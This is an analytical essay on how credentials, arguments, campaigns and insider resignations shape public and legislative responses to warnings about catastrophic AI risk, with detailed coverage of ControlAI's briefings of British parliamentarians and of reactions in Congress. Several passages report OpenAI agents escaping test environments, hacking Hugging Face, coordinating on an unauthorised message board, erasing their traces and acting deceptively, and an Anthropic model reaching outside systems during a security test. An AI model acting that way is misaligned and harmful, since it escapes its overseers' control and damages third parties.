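The public has fewer doubts about AI scientists' ability than about their trustworthiness and the harm their work may do. This does not show that people dismiss scientists who warn about AI, because the survey did not separate those who build AI from those who criticise it. Someone who thinks that AI science has dangerous side effects may already agree with Hinton. The small gap between liberals and conservatives suggests that scientists can talk about AI without half the audience dismissing them in advance, as often happens with climate change.

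Surveys measure what people think of a group, but those opinions may not affect how they judge a particular message. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta tested reactions to messages directly in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (2025), published by an economics institute in Bonn. They randomly assigned 2,142 American adults to read either a text about AI's effect on the environment or nothing. The text was either positive or negative, and it cited either a scientist or a news article. Participants then rated whether they expected AI to help or harm the environment, on a scale from −100 to 100.

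| Text | Citing a scientist | Citing a news article |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| Negative | −28.4 | −30.4 |

The content affected people's responses a good deal, but the source had hardly any effect. Brodeur and colleagues measured many outcomes, and the source affected only one, people's interest in buying an AI-enabled fridge. This is the closest of these randomised experiments to the question about AI, but the contrast between the sources was slight. The scientist was given no name or prize, and the news article was itself reporting research. The texts also gave concrete figures, such as the claim that adding AI to every Google search would use as much electricity as Ireland. Warnings about superintelligence can't include such a figure, so their audience may pay more attention to the speaker.

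An experiment on climate change bears more directly on whether to cite authorities or explain the evidence. Kim (2025), in *Persuasion in the Era of Distrust*, gave 1,435 Americans either an article predicting severe flooding in Miami or an unrelated article about Nobel laureates. One version of the flooding article cited experts and institutions that endorsed the forecast. Another explained how scientists measure sea levels and build their models. Reading a flooding article raised acceptance by 0.81 points over the unrelated article. Explaining the science raised it by 0.20 points more than citing experts did, a modest gain by comparison. This advantage was larger, at 0.31 points, among people with low trust in scientists and disappeared among those with high trust. Kim also varied the author, either a climate scientist with a doctorate or ChatGPT, and found no significant direct effect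 on acceptance.

The CAIS statement cites experts without giving an explanation, and campaigns such as ControlAI's do the same when they lead with famous signatories. Based on Kim's results, this should persuade people who trust scientists about as well as an explanation would, but be less persuasive to everyone else. Although readers came to believe the climate forecast, none of the versions Kim tested increased their support for climate policies, so a speaker may be believed and still have no influence on the policies people support.

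For *Public perception of scientists* (2023), Sonmez, Makarovs and Allum showed 1,005 American adults pairs of invented scientists in March 2020 and asked which one they would prefer as an adviser to local government. The scientists' political party, field and employer were prominent factors in people's choices. All the candidates were scientists, so participants could not choose a well-informed person without credentials. The importance of party also suggests that a professor's prize could have little influence on a legislator who thinks the professor supports the other party.

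### Company heads and a real incident

One set of tests did deal with catastrophic risk from AI. In July and August 2026, the message-testing firm Engagious held focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women to find the best case for AI safety rules. Participants turned a dial while they listened to show how they felt about each part of a message. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports the results.

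In July the script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Musk, Altman and Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned about it. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. For August, Engagious removed the three names and instead described a real incident in which an OpenAI model escaped from its test environment, hacked the company Hugging Face and behaved deceptively. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect", and conservatives who had dismissed the danger as fearmongering now found it plausible.

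Participants in these focus groups were not randomly assigned to a script, and the scripts differed in several ways. The August script also included an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction, and it replaced a weak argument that AI makes people dumber with a stronger one that it is dehumanising. The groups met weeks apart, members could influence each other, and Engagious does not say how many people took part. The incident probably helped, since participants reacted to it so strongly, but the groups cannot show how much of the change it caused. They also cannot show that names are useless, because no group heard about both the incident and the warnings.

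The July result also concerns only company heads, who have an obvious stake in the subject. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) points out that talk of danger supports the idea that only a few companies can build AI safely, and that this idea helps those companies raise money. Conservatives may have discounted the warnings for that reason, or because they disliked the three men. They might have responded differently to Hinton, who left Google before he spoke out.

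Participants in July supported all six policies that Engagious described, including government testing of AI systems and a "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe. A campaigner who wants a law may therefore not need to win the argument about extinction first. In Kim's experiment, by contrast, people accepted the forecast without changing their minds about policy. After testing messages on 1,063 people, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that public concern grows more when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health than when they talk about extinction.

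### A trial with legislators

None of these studies tested legislators, officials or their staff, and none varied the credentials of a person warning that AI could cause a catastrophe. Somebody could run such a trial fairly cheaply using Huber and colleagues' method. Four people would write a short warning together: a professor with a major prize, a researcher at an AI company, a rich founder with no degree in AI, and a self-taught writer. Each legislator's office would receive an email from one of them, chosen at random, with the warning, a true one-line biography and a request for a video call. Because all four would have written the warning, no email would contain a lie.

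Half the offices would get only the conclusion, and the other half would also get the full argument in plain language. The researchers could measure access by counting the offices that agree to a call. A short questionnaire would measure belief by asking how likely the reader thinks a catastrophe is, and appointment by asking whether the email's writer would make a suitable adviser. Influence would be much harder to measure. The researchers could track who sponsors AI bills over the following year, but one email will rarely change that. Ideally, they would also repeat the trial with other writers, so that the result does not depend on one professor's reputation or one founder's politics.

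Congress, with 535 voting members, is too small for this experiment. If 20% of offices would agree to talk to the self-taught writer and 30% to the professor, the researchers would need about 290 offices for each of the four names, or nearly 1,200 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. To detect whether the full argument removes the professor's advantage, they would need about 540 offices for each of the eight versions, or about 4,300 in total. The United States has more than 7,000 state legislators, so the larger trial is possible, but the four writers would have to hold roughly a thousand video calls with those who agreed to talk.

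The comparison between the short and full versions of the email would be the most useful, because the credentials view and the arguments view predict different results. If legislators can judge arguments, the professor should have a large advantage when the email gives only the conclusion and a much smaller one when it gives the reasons. If his advantage is equally large in both versions, either the offices are not reading the argument or they cannot tell whether it is good.

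## Campaigners and writers without credentials

The nonprofit ControlAI has run a rough version of this trial in the British Parliament, without random assignment. It campaigns for a ban on superintelligence and started with no contacts in Parliament. Its staff sent cold emails to members of both Houses and of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures, offered them a briefing, and asked everyone they met to sign a public statement. By 5 May 2026, according to lgonza and a co-author, 125 parliamentarians had signed. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords. About three people had done the parliamentary work, in more than 160 meetings over sixteen months.

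### Getting the meeting

The best account of how they did it is *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025), by the policy adviser who leads the work. She says that she first looked for parliamentarians interested in AI, which was slow, and that writing to everyone worked better than she expected. She followed up relentlessly when people did not reply, and says nobody got angry with her.

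She estimates that 80 to 85% of the parliamentarians she met were only somewhat familiar with AI, mainly from using chatbots for small tasks. One staffer told her that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes". An MP typically has three to five staff, who spend much of their time on constituents' problems, so a free 45-minute briefing was useful. Several MPs said it was refreshing to hear from someone other than a technology company. Credentials seem to have mattered little at this stage, probably because an MP risks little by agreeing to a meeting.

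García Martínez is an outsider to AI but not to public policy. In a sequel, *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, she describes herself as an economist and international affairs specialist by training, with a master's degree in philosophy and public policy from the London School of Economics. Some of her colleagues have backgrounds in technical research. Their success is good evidence that a campaigner doesn't need a doctorate in machine learning to meet MPs, but weaker evidence that the same emails would have worked for someone like Yudkowsky, who had no schooling after the eighth grade.

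### Whose names persuade an MP

In meetings with parliamentarians, García Martínez thought that she lacked "the authority or perceived credibility" to argue for extinction risk on her own. If she opened by saying that AI could cause extinction, the parliamentarian would ask how, and she would have to defend the claim before explaining anything about AI. So she began by quoting the CAIS statement and handing over the list of signatories. She briefly explained who Hinton and Bengio were and pointed out the heads of the big AI companies. Some parliamentarians remarked that even Bill Gates was on the list. Gates has no special expertise in AI safety, but he was probably one of the few names they already knew.

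Some parliamentarians objected that chief executives talk up AI to attract investment. García Martínez thought this was a fair concern, then cited signatories without that motive, such as Bengio and Hinton, and employees who had risked losing valuable shares by speaking out. With a long and varied list, a campaigner can answer doubts about one name by citing another.

She then gave an argument that a legislator could follow without expert help. Engineers have to show that a bridge will hold several times its expected load, and drug companies must test a medicine before they sell it. If AI is comparably dangerous, its makers should also have to show that it is safe first. Anyone who rejects this conclusion must either think the rules for bridges and drugs are too strict or deny that AI is comparably dangerous. A parliamentarian can form a view on the first point, but had mostly the names to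 rely on for the second. García Martínez also advises against dense technical detail, because parliamentarians won't speak publicly about something they can't explain in their own words. This is sensible advice for a campaigner, but it means that legislators hear little about the part of the argument that experts dispute.

ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* also relies on other people's authority. It begins by reporting what "Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists, and CEOs of leading AI companies" have said about extinction, and a signatory can accept that they said it whatever she thinks of the danger. She commits herself to more in the next part, which says that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security. The last part asks the government to keep its own promise of binding regulation, so a Labour MP could sign without opposing her party's policy.

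The first signatures were still the hardest to get. Staffers and MPs who saw an early version told ControlAI that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction". After about ten people had signed, the number grew steadily with each round of briefings. García Martínez reports that the work became easier once there were 40 to 50 supporters, because they introduced her to colleagues and MPs were more willing to join once people they trusted had done so. ControlAI now displays its supporters' names and faces on its website, including those of Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI, and invites other parliamentarians to appear beside them.

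Hinton's name gives a legislator some reason to think the claim is true. A colleague's name gives her much less reason, since the colleague probably heard the same briefing, but it reassures her that she can sign without looking foolish. By Goldman's reasoning, a hundred signatures gathered this way are far weaker evidence than a hundred independent judgements. Still, an MP who already half believes the warning may need that reassurance more than she needs further evidence.

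The success rates fit this account. In May 2025 García Martínez reported that one in three of the lawmakers she had met supported the campaign. A year later lgonza and a co-author put the overall rate at about 48.5%, excluding people who had signed before or without a meeting. If a third of the first 70 or so briefings produced signatures, about 60% of the later ones must have done so. That may overstate the change, because some people from the early meetings probably signed months afterwards. The pitch had also improved with practice, introductions may have led to friendlier listeners, and AI was in the news more. García Martínez mentions sexualised deepfakes and the visible pace of AI development as reasons the subject became easier to raise.

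By the same figures, 160 meetings would account for fewer than 80 signatures, so perhaps forty or more of the 125 people signed without first being briefed. Those people can hardly have been responding to ControlAI's full argument. They may have read about the subject elsewhere, or relied on the names.

### Signatures per staff-year

lgonza and the co-author compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and called it one of the fastest and most efficient they had found. Their conflict of interest goes beyond shared aims, because some ControlAI staff helped to found their group, Torchbearer Community, and ControlAI could comment on the draft before they published it.

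They consider the closest comparison to be Zero Hour, a small organisation that has asked parliamentarians to back a climate and nature bill since 2020. Another is the People's Pledge, which campaigned from 2011 for a referendum on membership of the European Union. Dividing signatures by the time that staff spent on Parliament gives a fairer comparison than the totals do:

| Campaign | Legislators signed | Staff-years | Signatures per staff-year | MPs per staff-year |
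|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 | 4 | 31 | About 12 |
| Zero Hour | 246 | 5.5 to 11 | 22 to 45 | 17 to 35 |
| People's Pledge | 87 | 3 to 5 | 17 to 29 | 17 to 29 |

ControlAI's rate of 31 falls in the middle of the range for Zero Hour, so the figures do not show that ControlAI was more efficient. Its rate also depends on when the work started. lgonza and the co-author count from December 2024, but García Martínez says the briefings began that September. Three people working from September would have put in five staff-years, which would lower the rate to 25.

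ControlAI does worse if only MPs are counted. About a quarter of its signatories sit in devolved legislatures, which have no say over a British AI law, and at least another third are in the House of Lords. It recruited about 46 MPs, or 7% of the House of Commons. Both other campaigns signed up MPs faster.

ControlAI did have a harder subject. Hardly any legislator had spoken about extinction from AI when it began, whereas Zero Hour started after Parliament had passed a climate law and declared a climate emergency. The People's Pledge had a wealthy chairman and a sympathetic press, and Boris Johnson signed within ten days. Zero Hour also has more than 75,000 registered supporters who put pressure on their MPs, and the table leaves out all of their time. ControlAI's British mailing list probably produced only five to ten signatures. A few people with an unfamiliar and alarming message seem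 to have done about as well as established campaigns with popular ones. That is a considerable achievement for outsiders, though less spectacular than their evaluators suggest.

### From signatures to a bill

In January 2026 the House of Lords held two debates on superintelligence, one about an international moratorium. In March Alex Sobel, a Labour MP and ControlAI supporter, proposed an amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The amendment would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Eleven MPs from three parties co-sponsored it, and ControlAI helped draft it.

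Sobel went further on 8 September, when he introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* reports that ControlAI drew up the bill, which would create criminal offences punishable by large fines or prison. ControlAI had used scientists' names to win over MPs, and it was now relying on an MP's authority to make its case to the House of Commons.

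Three days later more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to support the ban and to seek an international agreement while Britain held the G20 presidency. They included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). A ban is a much stronger demand than binding regulation, so a letter with so many names suggests that the earlier support was more than politeness.

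The government replied that the bill was not the right approach. The bill had a second reading scheduled for 13 November, but bills from individual MPs rarely become law without government support. ControlAI's campaign has not led to a law. Friends of the Earth had a much larger staff, and about 200,000 people wrote to their MPs as part of its campaign for a climate law. That campaign began in May 2005 and did better. The government announced a climate bill 18 months later, and Parliament passed it in 2008.

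It is hard to tell from a signature what someone believes. Luciana Berger, a member of the Lords who leads the campaign in Parliament, told a journalist that AI companies were racing towards something that could threaten humanity's existence. But *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that she also complained that Britain relied entirely on American and Chinese models, and said success would include large investment in British AI. Someone could sign mainly out of concern for national independence. Parliamentarians who speak in debates, table amendments or ask ministers awkward questions have given better evidence of belief, because these take time and invite criticism.

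The campaign has begun to spread to other countries. Andrea (2026), writing for ControlAI, reports that the group's work led to hearings on superintelligence in the Canadian Parliament. Two ControlAI staff testified, as did Malo Bourgon of MIRI and academics such as Tegmark and Krueger. ControlAI had a single employee in Canada. In the US Senate hearings that Leach studied, by contrast, any witness on AI risk from a campaign group also had a university or industry background. Canadian legislators evidently applied a looser standard, at least after a campaigner had spent months talking to them.

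### A bestseller and its readers

Neither Yudkowsky nor Soares has a doctorate or a university post, and their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives the full argument under their own names instead of deferring to scientists. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026; So8res is Soares's username), a post they wrote with a colleague to mark the book's first year, calls it an instant bestseller and lists admirers ranging from the actor Whoopi Goldberg to Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. The post also mentions Bengio, so even this book has been advertised partly with a Turing Award winner's name.

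Brad Sherman, a California congressman, held the book up in Congress in January 2026. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported that by September American and British legislators were both working on bills to ban superintelligence, which the book recommends. Senator Bernie Sanders was behind the American bill. Pinsent Masons thought it unlikely to get far in a Republican-majority Congress, and nobody has shown that the book caused either bill.

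Professors have also helped Yudkowsky and Soares find audiences. In a post also called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Aaronson wrote that he had failed to see as far ahead as they did and told his readers to update their views as he had. Aaronson (2026) hosted Soares for a talk at the University of Texas at Austin in February 2026. He was an established computer scientist vouching for two people without his qualifications because their predictions had held up better than his. People who prefer track records to credentials want experts to do this, but Aaronson had been friendly to Yudkowsky's ideas for years and is not typical of his field.

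### The Harvard audience

A month later Soares spoke at Harvard University, and the organisers surveyed the audience before and after. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the results. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as the possibility that language models understand human values better than earlier systems because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

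About 180 people came, and 89 could be matched across both surveys. They chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power if companies developed it largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the range around 50% to the range around 70%.

That sounds like a jump of 20 points, but the median could only move from one range to the next. The average rose by about 6 points, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people did not change their answer at all. Of the other 35, 29 gave a higher estimate and 6 a lower one. The effect depended heavily on how much people had already heard about the subject:

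| Familiarity before the event | People | Estimate rose | Estimate fell | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing before.

None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it. One explanation is that they already knew the arguments, so the talk gave them no reason to change their minds. Another is that people who know more are better at spotting weaknesses in the arguments. With only ten people, the result could also be chance. If experts were as likely to raise their estimates as the people who had heard "a great deal", there would be about an 8% chance that none of the ten would do so.

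Before the event, people's estimates did not depend on how much they knew about the subject. Afterwards, newcomers tended to be more worried than those who knew it best. A sceptic could say that the talk is most persuasive to people who can't yet judge it. A supporter could answer that newcomers had the most to learn, and that nobody had to rely on Soares's credentials because he gave his reasons.

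The study has more basic problems, most of which Kestin and Soares acknowledge. The speaker co-wrote it. The audience chose to attend a talk about a book with an alarming title, and 93% of the matched participants agreed beforehand with the sentence in the CAIS statement, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll. People who answer the same questions an hour after hearing a speaker may feel some pressure to agree with him. The study had no comparison group and no later survey to check whether the change lasted. Harvard's science division also helped host the event, so the audience was not judging an unknown writer on his arguments alone. The study is decent evidence that an hour of argument from someone without a doctorate can shift some interested people slightly, but legislators are usually less interested and have less time.

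### Attacks on the messenger

Yudkowsky's lack of schooling is easy to attack, but attacking it does little to weaken his claim about AI risk now that Hinton and Bengio say much the same thing.

Critics have said more about the community around him. In September 2026, eight days after Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the software engineer Duncan argued in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (2026) that the loudest warnings come from a single internet subculture about 25 years old. He describes its winter ceremony about the possible end of humanity, psychological workshops that former participants call coercive, and a breakaway group whose members have been linked to six deaths. He says alumni of the subculture now work in AI companies, safety institutes and the foundations that fund them, and that people need to understand this history before they trust the warnings.

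Even Astral Codex Ten, a sympathetic blog, calls MIRI "a group of loosely-organized weird people", one of whom insists on wearing a sparkly top hat in public. Such eccentricity worries people who advise campaigners to gain standing before they make strange claims.

Most of Duncan's essay, including its account of a breakaway group's crimes, has no bearing on whether superintelligence would be dangerous. His better point is that many of the people who warn about AI are not independent of one another, since they share friends, employers and donors. But this hardly applies to Hinton and Bengio, who were outside this community when they concluded that AI could be dangerous.

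ControlAI largely avoids these attacks through its choice of whom to name. In her advice to other campaigners, García Martínez quotes an essay by Yudkowsky on how to explain unfamiliar ideas, but with MPs she names Hinton, Bengio and the heads of AI companies. Yudkowsky's ideas can therefore affect a briefing even if the MP never hears his name, so an outsider's part in the debate is easy to underestimate.

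### Who moved the British government

By late 2026 the British government sounded much more like ControlAI than it had a year earlier. On 30 November Burnham told a parliamentary committee that humans had to remain in control of AI. He set out four principles for an international discussion: people must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and intervene, developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts must check developers' safety work, and AI should serve the public good. Byrne (2026) published the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*.

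Burnham was unusually clear about his sources. He read from a letter that the AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, had sent him the day before. It said that AI might advance faster than people's ability "to oversee and control" it. He also credited his conversations with other leaders and with AI companies, including Anthropic, some of whose people had told him that governments needed to step in. He did not list ControlAI among these sources. According to a written statement by the AI minister in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), the institute employs more than 100 technical specialists, so Burnham was relying on people with both credentials and an institutional position.

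ControlAI may have had some indirect effect even if politicians don't credit it, because they have good reasons to credit their own experts rather than campaigners. It had briefed the prime minister's office. Burnham said in September that AI would be at the top of his G20 agenda, and the 70 parliamentarians asked for something similar in their letter that month. In October, Narayan promised a specialist team to respond to serious incidents involving AI agents and said the government would look at strengthening the bill that Sobel had tried to amend.

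But much else had happened. OpenAI's agents had escaped and attacked other companies that summer, and Coxon had resigned in the same week that Sobel introduced his bill. Burnham told the committee that the authorities had received more reports of AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, also says that agents breaking out of tests and entering government systems had damaged public trust. Even ControlAI's supporters had changed what they cited. Ben Lake, a Welsh MP on its list, was due to lead the first debate in the Commons chamber on regulating advanced AI on 19 November. His remarks beforehand, reported in Davies's *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (2026), relied on these incidents and on the warning of an engineer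 who had left Anthropic.

Outsiders have clearly won access in Britain, with less money and fewer contacts than the third view implies they would need. They have also persuaded dozens of legislators to take public positions, and some of those legislators probably believe the warning. In each case they needed help from people of higher standing, such as scientists on a list, colleagues in Parliament or a professor with a lecture hall. They have most clearly influenced what Parliament discusses, since the amendment and the bill would be unlikely to have existed in the same form without ControlAI. Nobody can tell how much difference ControlAI made to government policy, because official experts and AI companies were urging much of what it wanted. The government refused its most distinctive demand, the ban.

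## Company insiders who speak out

Burnham and Lake had both cited current or former Anthropic employees. American legislators reacted even more strongly to one such insider, although he was 27 and had spent only three years in the industry.

### The resignation

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had worked there and at OpenAI on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from large amounts of text. He wrote that the people building AI believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade" and that the companies were "gambling with our lives". He had been at Anthropic for four months and gave up his equity to leave, as Mills reported in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026).

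*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hubinger replied within hours that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic employee, wrote that human extinction "could happen in the next few years". In *I Agree With Jacob*, the blogger paddo (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, as saying of Coxon, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him". On 12 September Amodei published an essay asking the industry to improve its models more slowly, and Altman agreed the same day.

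By then dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, had called for urgent action. Reuters' *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (2026) quotes Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, as saying Washington needed "to wake up", and reports that Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, asked Speaker Johnson for a special session on AI. Johnson kept to his planned vote on data centres. Solender reported that the House had only four more days in session before the midterm elections, and many Democrats were already talking about AI as a task for 2027.

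### What Congress has done since

When Coxon resigned, Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar, Republican senator Ted Cruz and the Republican majority leader, John Thune, were already writing the AI safety bill most likely to pass. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) cites congressional sources who said no other AI safety bill could pass before 2027. *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) reports that senators considered letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. By 29 September the talks had stalled. Cruz said in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) that a committee could not take up the bill until after the election.

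Other bills did no better. Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley pressed congressional leaders for a vote on theirs (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026). On 23 September Sanders unveiled his bill to ban superintelligence, which would also create a Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, 2026). Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). President Trump, who had called the warnings a "hoax", instead signed a voluntary accord with the heads of the leading companies, which commits them to internal controls and outside auditors.

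The Democrats then won both chambers in the midterms, and several of them made AI safety a priority for the next Congress. On 19 November Senator John Hickenlooper wrote to the two candidates for Senate majority leader that the Senate was "acting too slowly". He proposed a select committee on AI and asked them to consider banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). One of the candidates, Chris Van Hollen, replied with a plan for mandatory independent evaluations and a joint congressional committee (Giella, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*, 2026).

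Two House Democrats and a Republican also published an outline of a bill that would require safety frameworks and incident reports, and let the government stop a dangerous model in an emergency, but they were still asking for comments on it. On 4 December, the Associated Press article *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) still described action as an aim. Three months after Coxon resigned, Congress had more proposals but had not passed a law in response.

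The episode has had little influence in Congress so far. California's law on certifying independent AI evaluators is not good evidence of wider influence. The governor signed it the day after Coxon's announcement, but the state legislature had passed it before the announcement.

### What an insider knows

Coxon's posts drew 169 million views within five days, 28 times as many as Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024, by paddo's calculation. View counts are a crude measure, since the same person can see a post several times, but the difference is very large. Leike had a doctorate in the field, had helped lead OpenAI's team for controlling superintelligent systems, and publicly criticised the company when he left. If a job at an AI company were enough to make people listen, he should have drawn at least as much attention as Coxon.

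Coxon released no documents and described no particular incident, though he may have known something others did not. Ian Krietzberg, a journalist who covers AI, said that Coxon was "not revealing non-public information", and another journalist, Taylor Lorenz, accused him of "vagueposting". Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, quotes both and largely agrees with them, though she also thinks Coxon made it easier for other researchers to speak.

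Coxon's best-known sentence is about what AI researchers believe. He was well placed to know his colleagues' beliefs, and Hubinger and Marks could confirm them by stating their own, so their agreement is good evidence for his claim. It is weaker evidence that AI could kill everyone, because three people who worked at the same company probably did not reach that view independently, and Anthropic attracts people who are already worried about AI.

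The belief was already public, since Amodei and Altman had both signed the CAIS statement three years earlier. But the CAIS statement asked the world to make the risk a priority, while Coxon accused two named companies of creating it and carrying on regardless. An accusation makes a better news story, and this one spread further because staff at an accused company said it was true.

Coxon's more original claim was that neither company was acting responsibly, but he offered only his word for it. Some support came three weeks later, when, according to Lau and colleagues, The New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had set aside staff warnings about weak supervision of model tests to avoid delaying releases. Journalists had wanted this kind of detail from Coxon, but legislators had called for action without it.

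### Why giving up money makes a warning harder to fake

Economists call a sacrifice like Coxon's a costly signal. When speakers give up nothing to issue a warning, a listener cannot easily distinguish someone who believes it from someone who wants attention. Suppose the attention is worth $200,000 to either of them in book deals and speaking fees, and the believer would also pay $1 million to warn the public. Both will speak if doing so is free. But if speaking means giving up $500,000 in shares, the attention-seeker would lose $300,000 overall and so keeps quiet, while the believer still thinks it is worth doing.

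This can make a listener more confident in the warning, but only up to a point. Take a legislator who gives the extinction claim a 10% chance, and assume as before that a sincere expert would endorse it with probability 0.8 if it were true and 0.4 if it were false. Half of the people who might issue a warning are sincere, and the rest would issue it whether or not it was true. When warnings are free, hearing one should multiply her odds by

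(0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.9 / 0.7,

or about 1.3, which takes her to 12.5%. If the lost shares keep all the insincere people quiet, the factor is 2 and she should move to 18%. A larger sacrifice cannot take her any further, because it shows only that the speaker means what he says. People have given up much more than shares for beliefs that turned out to be false.

Kanchwala reports in *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* that Coxon left two months before his equity would have vested, so he gave up shares he did not yet fully own. Leaving then probably still cost him money, because he could have waited two months and given the same warning. A sceptic could add that he became famous overnight. Forlini notes that leaving early also protected him from an obvious attack, because nobody could say that he stood to make millions when Anthropic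 sold shares to the public.

Hubinger and Marks kept their jobs. Criticising an employer is usually risky, but less so when the chief executive agrees with the criticism. If people are more credible when they risk more by speaking out, Hubinger's and Marks's statements should have counted for less than Coxon's. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic had no plan is harder to dismiss, because it made the company look bad.

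An earlier case suggests that risking money is not enough to make people heed a warning. When the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. He expected to lose shares worth about $1.7 million, most of what he owned, though OpenAI later let him keep them. The press covered his decision and some senators questioned OpenAI about its contracts, but it did not lead dozens of legislators to call for urgent action on the risk of extinction.

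### The summer's incidents

Hundreds of OpenAI agents worked together when they hacked Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board and tried to erase traces of what they had done, as Carson recounts in *The people building the most powerful AI* (2026). Carson is president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, but his account draws on reports by OpenAI and two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research.

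These events made Coxon's warning easier to imagine. Hinton and Bengio had warned legislators in 2023 about systems that did not exist, while Coxon was talking about companies that had recently lost control of their own software. The day after he resigned, Anthropic disclosed a fourth case in which one of its models had reached outside systems during a security test.

Politicians also cite the incidents in their own explanations. Sara Jacobs, one of the House members behind November's outline, complained that companies' "own models break out of test environments". In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), published by Jacobs's office, her colleague Don Beyer cited "recent AI incidents" first and experts' warnings second. Hickenlooper mentioned warnings from "AI experts" but named none, and none of the three mentioned Coxon in these statements.

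Timing cannot be the whole explanation either. The Hugging Face attack had been public since July, but the rush of calls for action came in the three days after Coxon's posts. Jakob Pachocki, who leads research at OpenAI, also published his concerns about AI that week. He was much more senior than Coxon and wrote after the same incidents, yet Reuters attributed the alarm in Congress to the two Anthropic researchers. Pachocki had not resigned or accused anyone of gambling with people's lives.

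The incidents probably did the most to make the warning believable, and the resignation gave legislators a reason to respond that week. Coxon's job mattered because it let reporters present him as someone who knew what the companies were like. A degree would have added little to that, and neither Solender nor Forlini mentioned whether he had one. A self-taught writer who posted the same words would almost certainly have reached far fewer people.

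### Whose interests a warning serves

Many Republicans thought the warnings served the companies' business interests. Cruz told Raw Story that he saw "rent-seeking by giant companies" that wanted the government to protect them from new competitors (*'I'm not buying it'*, 2026). Rick Scott of Florida said that when he was governor, businesses that asked for regulation wanted less competition. Ted Budd of North Carolina wondered whether the companies were creating demand for security products they would later sell.

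Cruz had made this argument before Coxon resigned. In *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*, a statement published by the Senate Commerce Committee, he called such warnings part of "regulatory capture", in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. He also said the existential dangers were "all theoretical".

The suspicion is reasonable when the speaker is Amodei or Altman. A large company can afford compliance staff that a start-up can't. Conservatives in Engagious's focus groups were also unmoved by warnings from company heads. But the suspicion hardly applies to Coxon, who told the public that Anthropic was behaving irresponsibly. He had given up his stake in the company, so he would not benefit if his warning helped it.

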